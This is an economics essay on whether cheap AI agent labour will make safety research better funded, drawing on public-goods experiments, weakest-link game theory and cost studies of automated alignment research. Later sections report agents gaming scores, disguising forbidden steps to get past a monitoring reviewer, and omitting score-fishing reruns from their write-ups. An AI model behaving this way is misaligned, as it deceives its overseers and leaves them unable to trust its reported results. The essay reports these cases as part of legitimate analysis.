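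Varying the return is like varying the cost of research. If a dollar of research is worth 30 cents to whoever pays for it, a 60 per cent fall in cost raises that to 75 cents. Selfish players would ignore the change, because giving still loses them money, but Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten and found less free-riding when the return was higher. When they held the return constant, they found no statistical evidence that the larger groups gave less.

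The later study covered 87 experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of up to 100. In most of them, each round lasted several days and the whole game several weeks, and students played for up to three points of extra course credit on a 100-point scale. According to the summary in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, groups of 40 and 100 provided the good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10 at a return of 0.30, while group size made no significant difference at 0.75. This counts against the common belief that free-riding always gets worse as groups grow. However, holding the individual return constant makes a contribution far more valuable in a large group. At 0.30, a one-cent token produces 1.2 cents in total for a group of four and 30 cents for a group of 100.

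These experiments are good evidence that people give more when giving costs them less, even when they still lose money by giving. They provide little evidence about when contributors have bought enough, because in this game the last token is worth as much as the first. The students also knew the exact return on each gift, whereas a funder of research has to guess. They were dividing tokens that an experimenter had given them, and they had no shareholders or board to satisfy.

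Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, tested how price affects people giving their own money. In August 2005 a liberal civil-liberties organisation in the United States wrote to 50,083 previous donors. A randomly chosen third received an ordinary appeal. The others read that a fellow member would add $1, $2 or $3 to every dollar they gave, up to a limit, so each dollar the organisation received would cost them 50, 33 or 25 cents.

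| Offer | Share who gave | Donors' own money per letter | Total per letter, including the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| $1 for $1 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| $2 for $1 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| $3 for $1 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

On average, a match raised donors' own giving by 19 per cent, and a more generous match had no further effect. Counting only the donors' own money, Karlan and List put the price elasticity at about 0.3 between no match and a match, and at roughly zero between the different match rates. The elasticity ε in the earlier calculations refers to the amount of the good, so here it has to include the match. Moving from a one-for-one to a three-for-one match halved the price of each dollar the organisation received. Donors gave the same amount and the organisation received twice as much, so ε is 1, the value at which a fall in cost leaves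 the welfare loss unchanged.

Donors who ignored the price would also keep their spending constant. Some of the response to the first match may have come from its announcement, which could suggest that the cause was urgent or that someone well informed trusted the organisation. The match raised giving by 55 per cent in states that had voted for George W. Bush and hardly at all in other states, although the prices were identical. Cheaper research doesn't come with another donor's endorsement.

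Tax deductions, which lower the price of giving, provide a second source of evidence. Karlan and List cite work by Auten, Sieg and Clotfelter in which a lasting 1 per cent fall in price raises gifts by 0.79 to 1.26 per cent, and a temporary one raises them by 0.40 to 0.61 per cent. The estimates for lasting changes are more relevant to AI labour, and they again range from below 1 to above it, though Karlan and List warn that such estimates vary widely between studies.

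None of this evidence comes from organisations that commission research. The letters excluded people who had previously given more than $1,000, and the average gift was about $45. A foundation that compares projects by results per dollar should respond more strongly to cost than someone answering a postal appeal, but that is a guess these studies cannot confirm.

### Donors who enjoy giving

The model assumes that donors care only about the total. James Andreoni argued in 1989 and 1990 that many also get satisfaction from the act of giving, often called *warm glow*. These donors don't see a government-funded study as a substitute for one they fund themselves, so public money displaces less private money. This is a good objection to complete neutrality. It also fits the usual laboratory finding, reported in *Matching Contributions and the Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, that people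 give something, but less than would be best for the group.

Warm glow does not help the argument from cheap research, because it also weakens the link between giving and what the gift achieves. As the number of donors grows, each gift matters less to the total, and Karlan and List explain that warm glow eventually becomes the only motive left. A donor who cares only about the size of their own gift has no reason to respond to a match. In a survey by Kahneman and Knetsch, people were willing to pay about as much to improve fish stocks in British Columbia's fresh waters as in all of Canada's. Economists dispute such findings, partly because respondents did not actually have to pay. But suppose a company budgets $1 million a year for public safety research because it wants a reputation for supporting it. Halving the cost of research doubles the amount the company buys, but its budget would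 be the same whether ten or ten thousand useful studies remained undone.

### The wrong mix

The discussion so far has assumed only one kind of research. Cornes and Itaya (2004) show in *Models with Two or More Public Goods* that when there are several public goods, voluntary provision generally yields the wrong mix as well as too little overall. Moving money from one good to another, with suitable compensation, could then make everyone better off without increasing total spending.

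Their example has two people and two public goods. One person cares twice as much about the first good as about the second, and the other has the opposite preference. Safety research could fit this pattern. A developer can easily measure how often a model misbehaves on a fixed set of tests and act on the result, but it is much harder to establish how the model would behave in situations nobody has thought to test. Suppose a developer wants twice as much of the measurable work as of the harder work, a charity wants the reverse, and the developer has three-quarters of their combined money.

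In Cornes and Itaya's equilibrium, two-ninths of all the money goes to hard topics and four-ninths to measurable ones, which is the developer's preferred ratio. Another dollar would be worth $1.25 to the two parties together if spent on measurable work and $2 if spent on hard work. Both figures exceed a dollar, so there is too little of each kind of work, but the shortage is worse for the hard topics.

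Giving the charity a larger share of the money may not correct this. If its share rises from an eighth to a third at the developer's expense, the amounts of both kinds of work stay the same, because the developer withdraws money from hard topics as the charity adds it. The mix starts to shift only when the charity's share passes a third, since by then the developer has no money left in hard topics to withdraw. A funder who wants more work on hard topics should therefore look for ones that developers don't currently fund.

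Automation could skew the mix of work further if it lowers costs mainly where agents can check their own results against a score. With the preferences in this example, if measurable work falls to a tenth of its cost, funders still spend the same amount on each kind, so they get ten times as much measurable work but no more work on the hard topics. If funders see the two as closer substitutes than this example assumes, they will move money out of the hard topics, and less of that work will get done.

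## Whether safety depends on total effort, the best effort or the weakest effort

The calculations so far have added contributions together, so only the total mattered. Ten studies from a company and ten from a charity made 20. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. The level of a *best-shot good* depends only on the largest single contribution, and the level of a *weakest-link good* depends only on the smallest.

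Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's example of a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant can build a dyke against the rising sea. Water that gets over the lowest dyke floods the whole island, so nobody gains by building higher than that. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses city walls to illustrate all three rules. The strength of a single wall may depend on the total work put into it (the sum rule). If the wall varies in height, its lowest point may decide whether the city holds out. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest one matters.

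### What a lower cost does under each rule

Suppose two landowners, A and B, each decide whether to build a dyke. Under the sum rule, each dyke is worth $2 million to each owner. Under the best-shot rule, one dyke is worth $4 million to each owner and a second adds nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, two dykes are worth $4 million to each owner and one alone is worth nothing. The table gives the net gain to A and then to B, in millions of dollars.

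| Cost of a dyke | Who builds | Sum | Best shot | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Only A | −1, 2 | 1, 4 | −3, 0 |
| 3 | Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | Both | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 1 | Only A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | −1, 0 |
| 1 | Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under the sum rule, neither owner builds when building costs $3 million, although both would gain if both built. When it costs $1 million, each owner builds regardless of what the other does, so the argument from cheap research works in this case.

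Under the best-shot rule, one dyke is enough. At either cost, each owner would pay for it alone but would rather the other did. If they must decide at the same time, then in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each builds with a probability of 25 per cent when a dyke costs $3 million and 75 per cent when it costs $1 million. As the cost falls, the chance that nobody builds drops from 56 to 6 per cent, but the chance that both build, wasting one dyke, rises from 6 to 56 per cent. An owner who can also choose the dyke's height still builds too low.

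The weakest-link column has two equilibria at either cost, because A wants to build if B does, but not otherwise. Neither owner can free-ride, since one who doesn't build floods his own land too, but each may fear that the other won't build. A should build only if the chance that B will is above 75 per cent when building costs $3 million, or above 25 per cent when it costs $1 million.

When effort can take any value, a simple weakest-link payoff is

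payoff = v × (lowest effort) − c × (own effort)

where *v* is what each party gains from a unit of the lowest effort and *c* is the cost of a unit of its own. Suppose everyone is making the same effort. A party that does one unit more pays *c* and gains nothing, because the lowest effort hasn't changed. A party that does one unit less saves *c* but loses *v*. As long as *c* is below *v*, nobody wants to move, and this is true at every common level from the minimum to the maximum. Cutting *c* from 90 per cent of *v* to 10 per cent leaves the set of equilibria exactly as it was, so theory alone gives no reason to expect that cheaper effort will raise safety.

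### Experiments on the weakest link

The best-known test is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, and then learned the lowest choice in the group. Each student earned $1.30 for the round if everyone chose 7, and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

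Choices varied widely at first, then fell, and within ten rounds 72 per cent of the students were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and 84 per cent chose the highest effort at once, rising to 96 per cent by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game but didn't trust a large group to take the risk. Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. When the partners stayed together, 90 per cent of students reached the highest effort within seven rounds.

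These groups faced a cost of either half of *v* or zero. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, compared two positive costs. They randomly paired 60 students in each of ten rounds, and each student chose an effort between 110 and 170. Each student earned, in cents, the lower of the two efforts minus the cost of their own effort. A unit of effort cost a quarter of *v* in half the sessions and three-quarters in the other half. Efforts began near the middle of the range in both sets of sessions, but in the last three rounds they averaged 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost, although the equilibria were the same.

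Students respond this way even without practice. Goeree and Holt's *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* reports a game that 50 students played only once at each cost. Their choices clustered at the top of the range when a unit of effort cost a tenth of *v* and at the bottom when it cost nine-tenths of *v*.

Goeree and Holt explain the difference by the cost of mistakes. A student who does a unit more than the partner wastes *c*, while a student who does a unit less loses *v* − *c*, so a lower *c* makes it safer to err on the side of doing more. For larger groups, their theory predicts high effort if *n* × *c* is below *v* and low effort if it is above. In groups of three, effort rose when *c* was a tenth of *v* and fell when it was half, as predicted, though they ran only one session at each cost. By this rule, 15 parties would need *c* to be below about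 7 per cent of *v*. In the Texas A&M groups whose effort fell to the lowest level, *c* was about seven times that limit.

A temporary fall in the cost of effort can raise effort even after the cost goes back up. In *Leading to Efficient Coordination*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2022) put 248 students into fixed groups of four for 30 rounds and changed the cost every ten rounds. In groups that started with a cost of half of *v*, the average lowest effort towards the end of the first ten rounds was about 133 or 140, depending on how much students could see of each other's choices. It rose to about 151 after the cost fell to a tenth of *v*. After the cost went back up for the final ten rounds, it was still between 151 and 154 late in that period. Effort did not collapse in these groups of four, so the collapse at Texas A&M may have been partly due to group size. Many students also chose more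 effort than they expected from the others, which Feri and colleagues interpret as an attempt to lead the group to higher effort.

So cheaper effort seems to raise the weakest contribution, at least when it becomes cheaper for everyone. But all the students in a group had the same costs and would have earned most if everyone had chosen the maximum effort. The experiments test whether people who want the same outcome can trust each other to work for it, and AI developers may not want the same outcome.

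### Finding a method and applying it

Discovering a method for a single safety problem resembles a best-shot good. Other developers can use Anthropic's training on ethical advice without repeating the search for it, and a slightly worse remedy for the same problem would have added little. Across the whole field, however, findings about different problems add up, and a replication that confirms a result also has some value. Cheap agents should therefore help discovery in much the way the table suggests. More parties can afford to look for a method, so it is less likely that nobody does, though some will duplicate each other's work.

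Applying a method resembles a weakest-link good if one careless developer can cause harm that reaches everyone. Trout argues that the industry itself faces this problem, because a disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Trout also cites the "unilateralist's curse": the more well-meaning parties act independently on imperfect knowledge, the more likely it is that one of them makes a harmful mistake. If each of ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 40 per cent. If better research cut each developer's chance of error to 1 per cent, but cheap research labour raised the number of developers able to build such a model to 50, the overall chance would still be about 40 per cent.

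Many harms do not depend only on the weakest effort. When a travel agency's chatbot gives bad advice, customers of more careful agencies are unaffected. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* allows for goods between the sum and the weakest link by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smaller ones more weight. Suppose the least careful of three developers has a weight of 1, the next a half and the most careful a quarter. An extra unit of effort from the least careful developer then does four times as much good as one from the most careful, but both help.

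Varian shows that in a pure weakest-link case, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs determines the level of effort, because the others have no reason to do more. Suppose an accident would cost the larger of two developers $100 million and the smaller $10 million, and is certain without safety work. Each unit of effort costs a developer $1 million and removes 63 per cent of the remaining risk, but only if the other developer matches it. The smaller developer stops when the risk is down to 10 per cent. The larger one would have continued until it was 1 per cent, and a risk of 1.8 per cent would be best for the two together.

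If the cost of effort falls by 90 per cent for both developers, the risk drops from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. This is a large improvement, although the best joint level also drops in proportion, to 0.18 per cent. If the cost falls only for the larger developer, the risk stays at 10 per cent. Cheap research therefore helps here only if it reduces the cost of applying safety methods for the developer that cares least.

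There is a good case that cheap research labour would raise the weakest effort. Researchers can look for methods that are cheap to apply as well as effective. Anthropic's method, for example, needs relatively little training data. Agents can also do much of the work of adopting a method, such as adapting it to a different model, generating the training examples and running the tests. A small company can hire the same agents as a large one, so these savings should reach the developers that lag behind. The experiments also suggest that lowering everyone's costs can raise the effort of a whole group.

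The reply is convincing for labour costs. Adoption also has costs that agents may not reduce, including delay while competitors release their models and the loss of features that customers like. Suppose applying a method takes $2 million of staff time and a delay that loses $8 million in sales. If agents do the staff's work for a tenth of the price, the total cost falls by only 18 per cent. A developer may also gain so little from preventing an accident that it would not adopt the method at any likely price.

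If a developer would save too little to justify extra safety effort, other parties could pay it to make that effort. In the example with two developers, at the original cost, cutting the risk from 10 to 1.8 per cent would take about $1.7 million of extra effort from each. The cut would save the smaller developer only $0.8 million but the larger one $8.2 million, so a payment of $1 million from the larger to the smaller would leave both better off.

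A legal standard can achieve something similar. In Varian's model, a party that takes less than a set level of care must compensate the other if the system fails. With the right standard, neither party wants to take less care than it requires, and each knows what to expect of the other. The effect of regulation also depends on who is regulated. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules for the specialist alone can reduce safety, while suitable standards for both can make the system safer and better-performing than it would be with no rules.

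Research may also make the careless developer's actions matter less. Brooks objects that Anarchia was never a true weakest-link case, because an owner who distrusts the neighbours can build a dyke around his own land. If two owners split a square island equally, each would need a dyke as long as three sides of the square instead of two. Protection would cost half as much again but would no longer depend on anyone else. The counterpart for AI is a defence that works whichever developer was careless, such as software that lets a hospital withstand attacks by any AI system. Finding such a defence is again a best-shot problem, and cheap agents could reduce the cost of both finding and installing it. The defence would not help against an accident that turned the public against the whole industry, or against any other harm that the hospital could not keep outside its own systems.

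## What an hour, a result and a trusted result cost

The calculations so far have assumed that research has become cheaper, but whether it has depends on what you are buying. Anthropic has published two figures for the price of an hour of an AI agent's work on automated safety research. A result that scores well on a test costs much more than an hour, because it may take hundreds of agent-hours and a lot of computing. A result that holds up in use costs even more, because some high-scoring results fail in real products and someone has to find out which ones.

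Suppose an agent-hour costs $10 and producing a high-scoring training method takes 100 agent-hours, or $1,000. If testing a method in a real product costs $2,000 and one method in five works, each working method costs $15,000. If the agents were free, each working method would still cost $10,000.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do, and they will not always be able to supply correct answers for those systems to learn from. Researchers call the problem *weak-to-strong supervision*. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had AI agents work on a version of it in which a small model takes the place of the people. The small model judges which of two chatbot replies is better, and a student model eight times as large learns from those judgements, mistakes included. The score is called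 the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that reaches 65 per cent scores 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. One of their simple methods scored 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, and then on all of them.

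The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. That is far below the $150 an hour that Anthropic's later study gives for human researchers. But the agents worked about seven times as many hours as the two people, who would have cost a similar $16,800 at that rate, not counting their computing, if they worked eight hours a day for a total of 112 hours. The agents scored much higher, though the two people were only tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones.

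The 0.97 also needs some discounting, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they had used the final test to guide their search. The researchers also tested the two best methods on new tasks, in which the student judged whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding.

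The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested this way. The method relied on the student's preferences between replies before training, which were too weak on the production data. The researchers suspect they measured those preferences too crudely. One failed attempt is little evidence about the agents' other ideas, but it means the $18,000 had not yet bought anything Anthropic could use in a product.

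The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Some retrained the same model from many random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best. The researchers had foreseen none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

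### Ten failures at four dollars an hour

Anthropic's second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave agents the more practical job of reducing ten common failures, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small, freely available model. An agent would read the literature, write a short paper describing a method before seeing any results, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip.

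Three to five public tests then measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. A method got credit only if it improved the score on every test and did not make the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A monitoring agent read the code beforehand and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

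The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap (for flattery) to 96 per cent (for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored). For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Using several tests at once seems to have mattered, because the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised for only one.

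For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $130, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

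The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers never saw how their ideas scored, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and could learn from every result. The best of 150 noisy scores is also probably partly due to luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average over several runs, against an average of 20 per cent for six human ideas. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine. They also found that agents did no better or worse when given a human idea to start from.

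Cheating was rarer than in April, or at least the monitors found less of it. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Others had imitated the format of a test in their training data, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. The agents often wrote down what they were doing in their reasoning, which made them easier to catch than a more secretive system would be.

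A further experiment was closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual safety training. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The agent's result was much better than April's half a point. However, the agent was optimising for the same automated audit that gave the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Anthropic did not measure political bias, for example, or test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

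The methods may also have damaged abilities that nobody tested. In the web version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues write more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

### What the two hourly prices include

The figures of $22 per agent-hour in April and $4 in August cover different costs, so they don't show that the price fell. The April figure includes both training models and *inference*, which means running the agents themselves. The August figure includes only inference and leaves out the chips on which the agents trained their models.

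Neither study reports how its costs divide between inference and computing for experiments, but a rough estimate is possible. In August, a full run on one failure used five agents for up to 48 hours, so at $4 per agent-hour, inference cost at most $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 chip-hours, or $225 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. If each agent instead kept a chip for the whole run, to cover testing and idle time, the total would be up to 240 chip-hours, or $720. The April figures in the table are estimates that use the same $4 rate for inference and count the rest of the $18,000 as computing.

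| Run | Inference | Computing | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, chips used only for training | $960 | $225 | 19% |
| August, one chip per agent throughout | $960 | $720 | 43% |
| April, with inference at $4 an hour | $3,200 | $14,800 | 82% |

The April row is the least certain. It implies each agent used about six chips around the clock, which is possible, but the agents may simply have used more inference than the later ones. In August, the full cost of an agent-hour was probably between $5 and $7, which is still a small fraction of a researcher's pay.

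Neither price includes the work of the people who chose the problems, built and validated the tests, and looked for cheating. Wen and colleagues report that in April, understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with such solutions would have. They expect this to change if agents start to produce methods that people cannot easily follow.

### Research without a score to chase

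In both Anthropic studies, the agents had a number to improve. Much research has no such number, and agents' results there have been poor, even though their hours are cheap.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about how to control the persona a language model adopts. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for inference and separate credits for computing.

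The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The agent on the other project tried a handful of signals, found that none worked and argued that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

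AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults along the way, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They had the money to start again, since neither used even half of its inference budget. They spent roughly $7 to $9 an hour. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, or about $60 an hour, and made many of the same mistakes. An agent-hour is evidently not a standard unit, and it did not buy a publishable paper at either price.

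The agents did produce some minor findings that interested the authors, including that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely. The study cannot show how often agents would fail, because it covered only two projects and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own approach. Some of the team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Still, the faults they describe are specific, and neither paper was near the borderline.

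The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could improve a score when doing so required a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 chip-hours, worth thousands of dollars. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Owen and Bye accounted for that. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

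Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own. The researchers therefore had to check every result themselves. A funder who relied on the write-ups would have paid for two results that looked like successes but were worth almost nothing.

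Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human technique in their training data but still did not match it. This suggests that carrying out a known idea can also be difficult for agents, at least when it needs long and delicate training runs. The test covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier, so the result could soon be out of date.

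*FrontierML* (2026), a November report by the news site Radar Digital, describes a similar outcome on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges. Agents have 12 hours and must devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target. The report is very short, so it adds only a little evidence.

### Which safety work has become cheap

The strongest example of cheap automated research is the search for training methods that address a known failure, when several good tests exist and each trial takes minutes. An agent-hour then costs a few dollars, a high-scoring method costs perhaps one or two thousand dollars, and many of the methods hold up on tests the agents never saw. Engineering has also become cheap in most other projects. A researcher with a well-chosen question can delegate the literature search, the code and the experiments to agents,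 then judge what the results mean.

The cost of choosing what to measure has not fallen as much. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what a safe system would be and how to recognise one. Designing a good test is often the hardest part of experimental research, and Cotton-Barratt argues that, for automation, it belongs with the conceptual work because neither has a reliable signal of progress. Cheaper experiments make good tests more valuable, since each test can now guide thousands of agent-hours of work.

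It may be impossible to put a price on a trusted result when a research task has no clear criteria for success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many such tasks, and that agents could produce a convincing but wrong assessment of a system's safety without intending to deceive. A developer might then pay very little for a result, trust it and release a dangerous model.

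Some failures also have no test yet, because they are new or very rare. Others may appear only when a model works on a task for days, so each trial takes days. Chen and colleagues expect safety research on such failures to progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

Experiments on large models are a further exception, because most of their cost is computing rather than labour. The OpenRSI Index, a collection of realistic model-development tasks for agents, lists sample projects that need about 5,800 to 20,900 chip-hours per run. At $3 per chip-hour, a run would cost about $17,000 to $63,000, compared with $1.50 for a half-hour trial in the August study. An agent supervising the most expensive run for a week, at $4 an hour, would add about 1 per cent to the cost.

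## Why cheap labour need not make research cheap

If the agents had been free, the August study would have cost less than half as much, but the cost of the largest OpenRSI runs would barely change. How far cheaper labour can reduce the cost of research depends on the share of that cost spent on computing and on how easily extra labour can replace computing.

### A floor under the cost

Suppose that research needs two inputs, labour at a price *w* and experimental computing at a price *r*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, relate these inputs to research output with a formula that economists use for many kinds of production:

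Q = [γ·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *X* is the amount of computing, *L* is the amount of labour, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of computing. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other when their relative price changes. A funder who buys the cheapest mix chooses

X/L = [γ/(1−γ)]^σ · (w/r)^σ

so if labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to computing, the funder uses about σ per cent more labour for each unit of computing. When σ is zero, the proportions never change, just as a haulage firm needs one driver per lorry whatever drivers earn.

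With the cheapest mix, a unit of research costs

c = [γ^σ·r^(1−σ) + (1−γ)^σ·w^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

or, when σ is exactly 1, (r/γ)^γ·(w/(1−γ))^(1−γ). As *w* approaches zero, there are two possibilities:

- If σ is 1 or more, the cost falls to zero.
- If σ is below 1, the term containing *w* vanishes and the cost falls only to a floor of γ^(σ/(1−σ))·r.

If γ and σ are both ½ and both prices are 1, a unit of research uses one unit of each input and costs 2. If the price of labour drops to 0.01, the cheapest mix is 5.5 units of labour and 0.55 units of computing, which costs 0.605. The extra labour replaces almost half of the computing. But no amount of labour can bring the computing below half a unit, so the cost cannot fall below ½.

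The table gives the cost of a unit of research for other values of σ, with γ still at ½ and the price of computing at 1.

| Price of labour | σ = 0 | σ = ½ | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0001 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Floor | 1 | 0.5 | None | None |

A value of σ slightly below 1 makes little practical difference. When σ is 0.9, the cost of research has a floor, but that floor is about a thousandth of the starting cost.

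A higher cost floor can preserve the gap between voluntary and efficient provision. In the earlier example with 100 parties and a limit to useful research, suppose that a study costs $20,000, half of it for computing, and σ is ½. No party pays for a study at that price, and the welfare loss is $480 million. Free labour would cut the cost to $5,000. The parties would then buy 500 studies when 995 would be efficient, and the loss would still be about $123 million.

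### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by looking at how the ratio of computing to labour changed as their relative price changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two very different estimates from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Measuring computing directly gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would mean no floor. The estimate fell to −0.10 when computing was replaced with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour cannot replace experiments at all.

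The results differ because computing became cheaper while experiments scaled to frontier models became more expensive. The price of computing fell sharply relative to wages, yet computing took up a growing share of spending. Buyers spend a larger share on an input that is getting cheaper only if they readily substitute it for the other input, which implies that σ is above 1. But frontier models were also growing. If the price of computing halves while the largest model needs ten times as much of it, an experiment at a given fraction of that model's size costs five times as much. When the input is defined as experiments of this kind, the companies were spending a larger share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they could not easily replace it with labour.

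The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They also estimated many of the wages from sources such as job advertisements. When they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89.

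*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. That is a ratio of experiments to training of nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. The two figures may define research differently. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade would.

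Applying either estimate to cheap agents raises a further problem. Computing was becoming cheaper relative to labour during the period studied, and agents reverse that trend. The companies were also mostly trying to make models more capable, and safety research may need a different mix of inputs.

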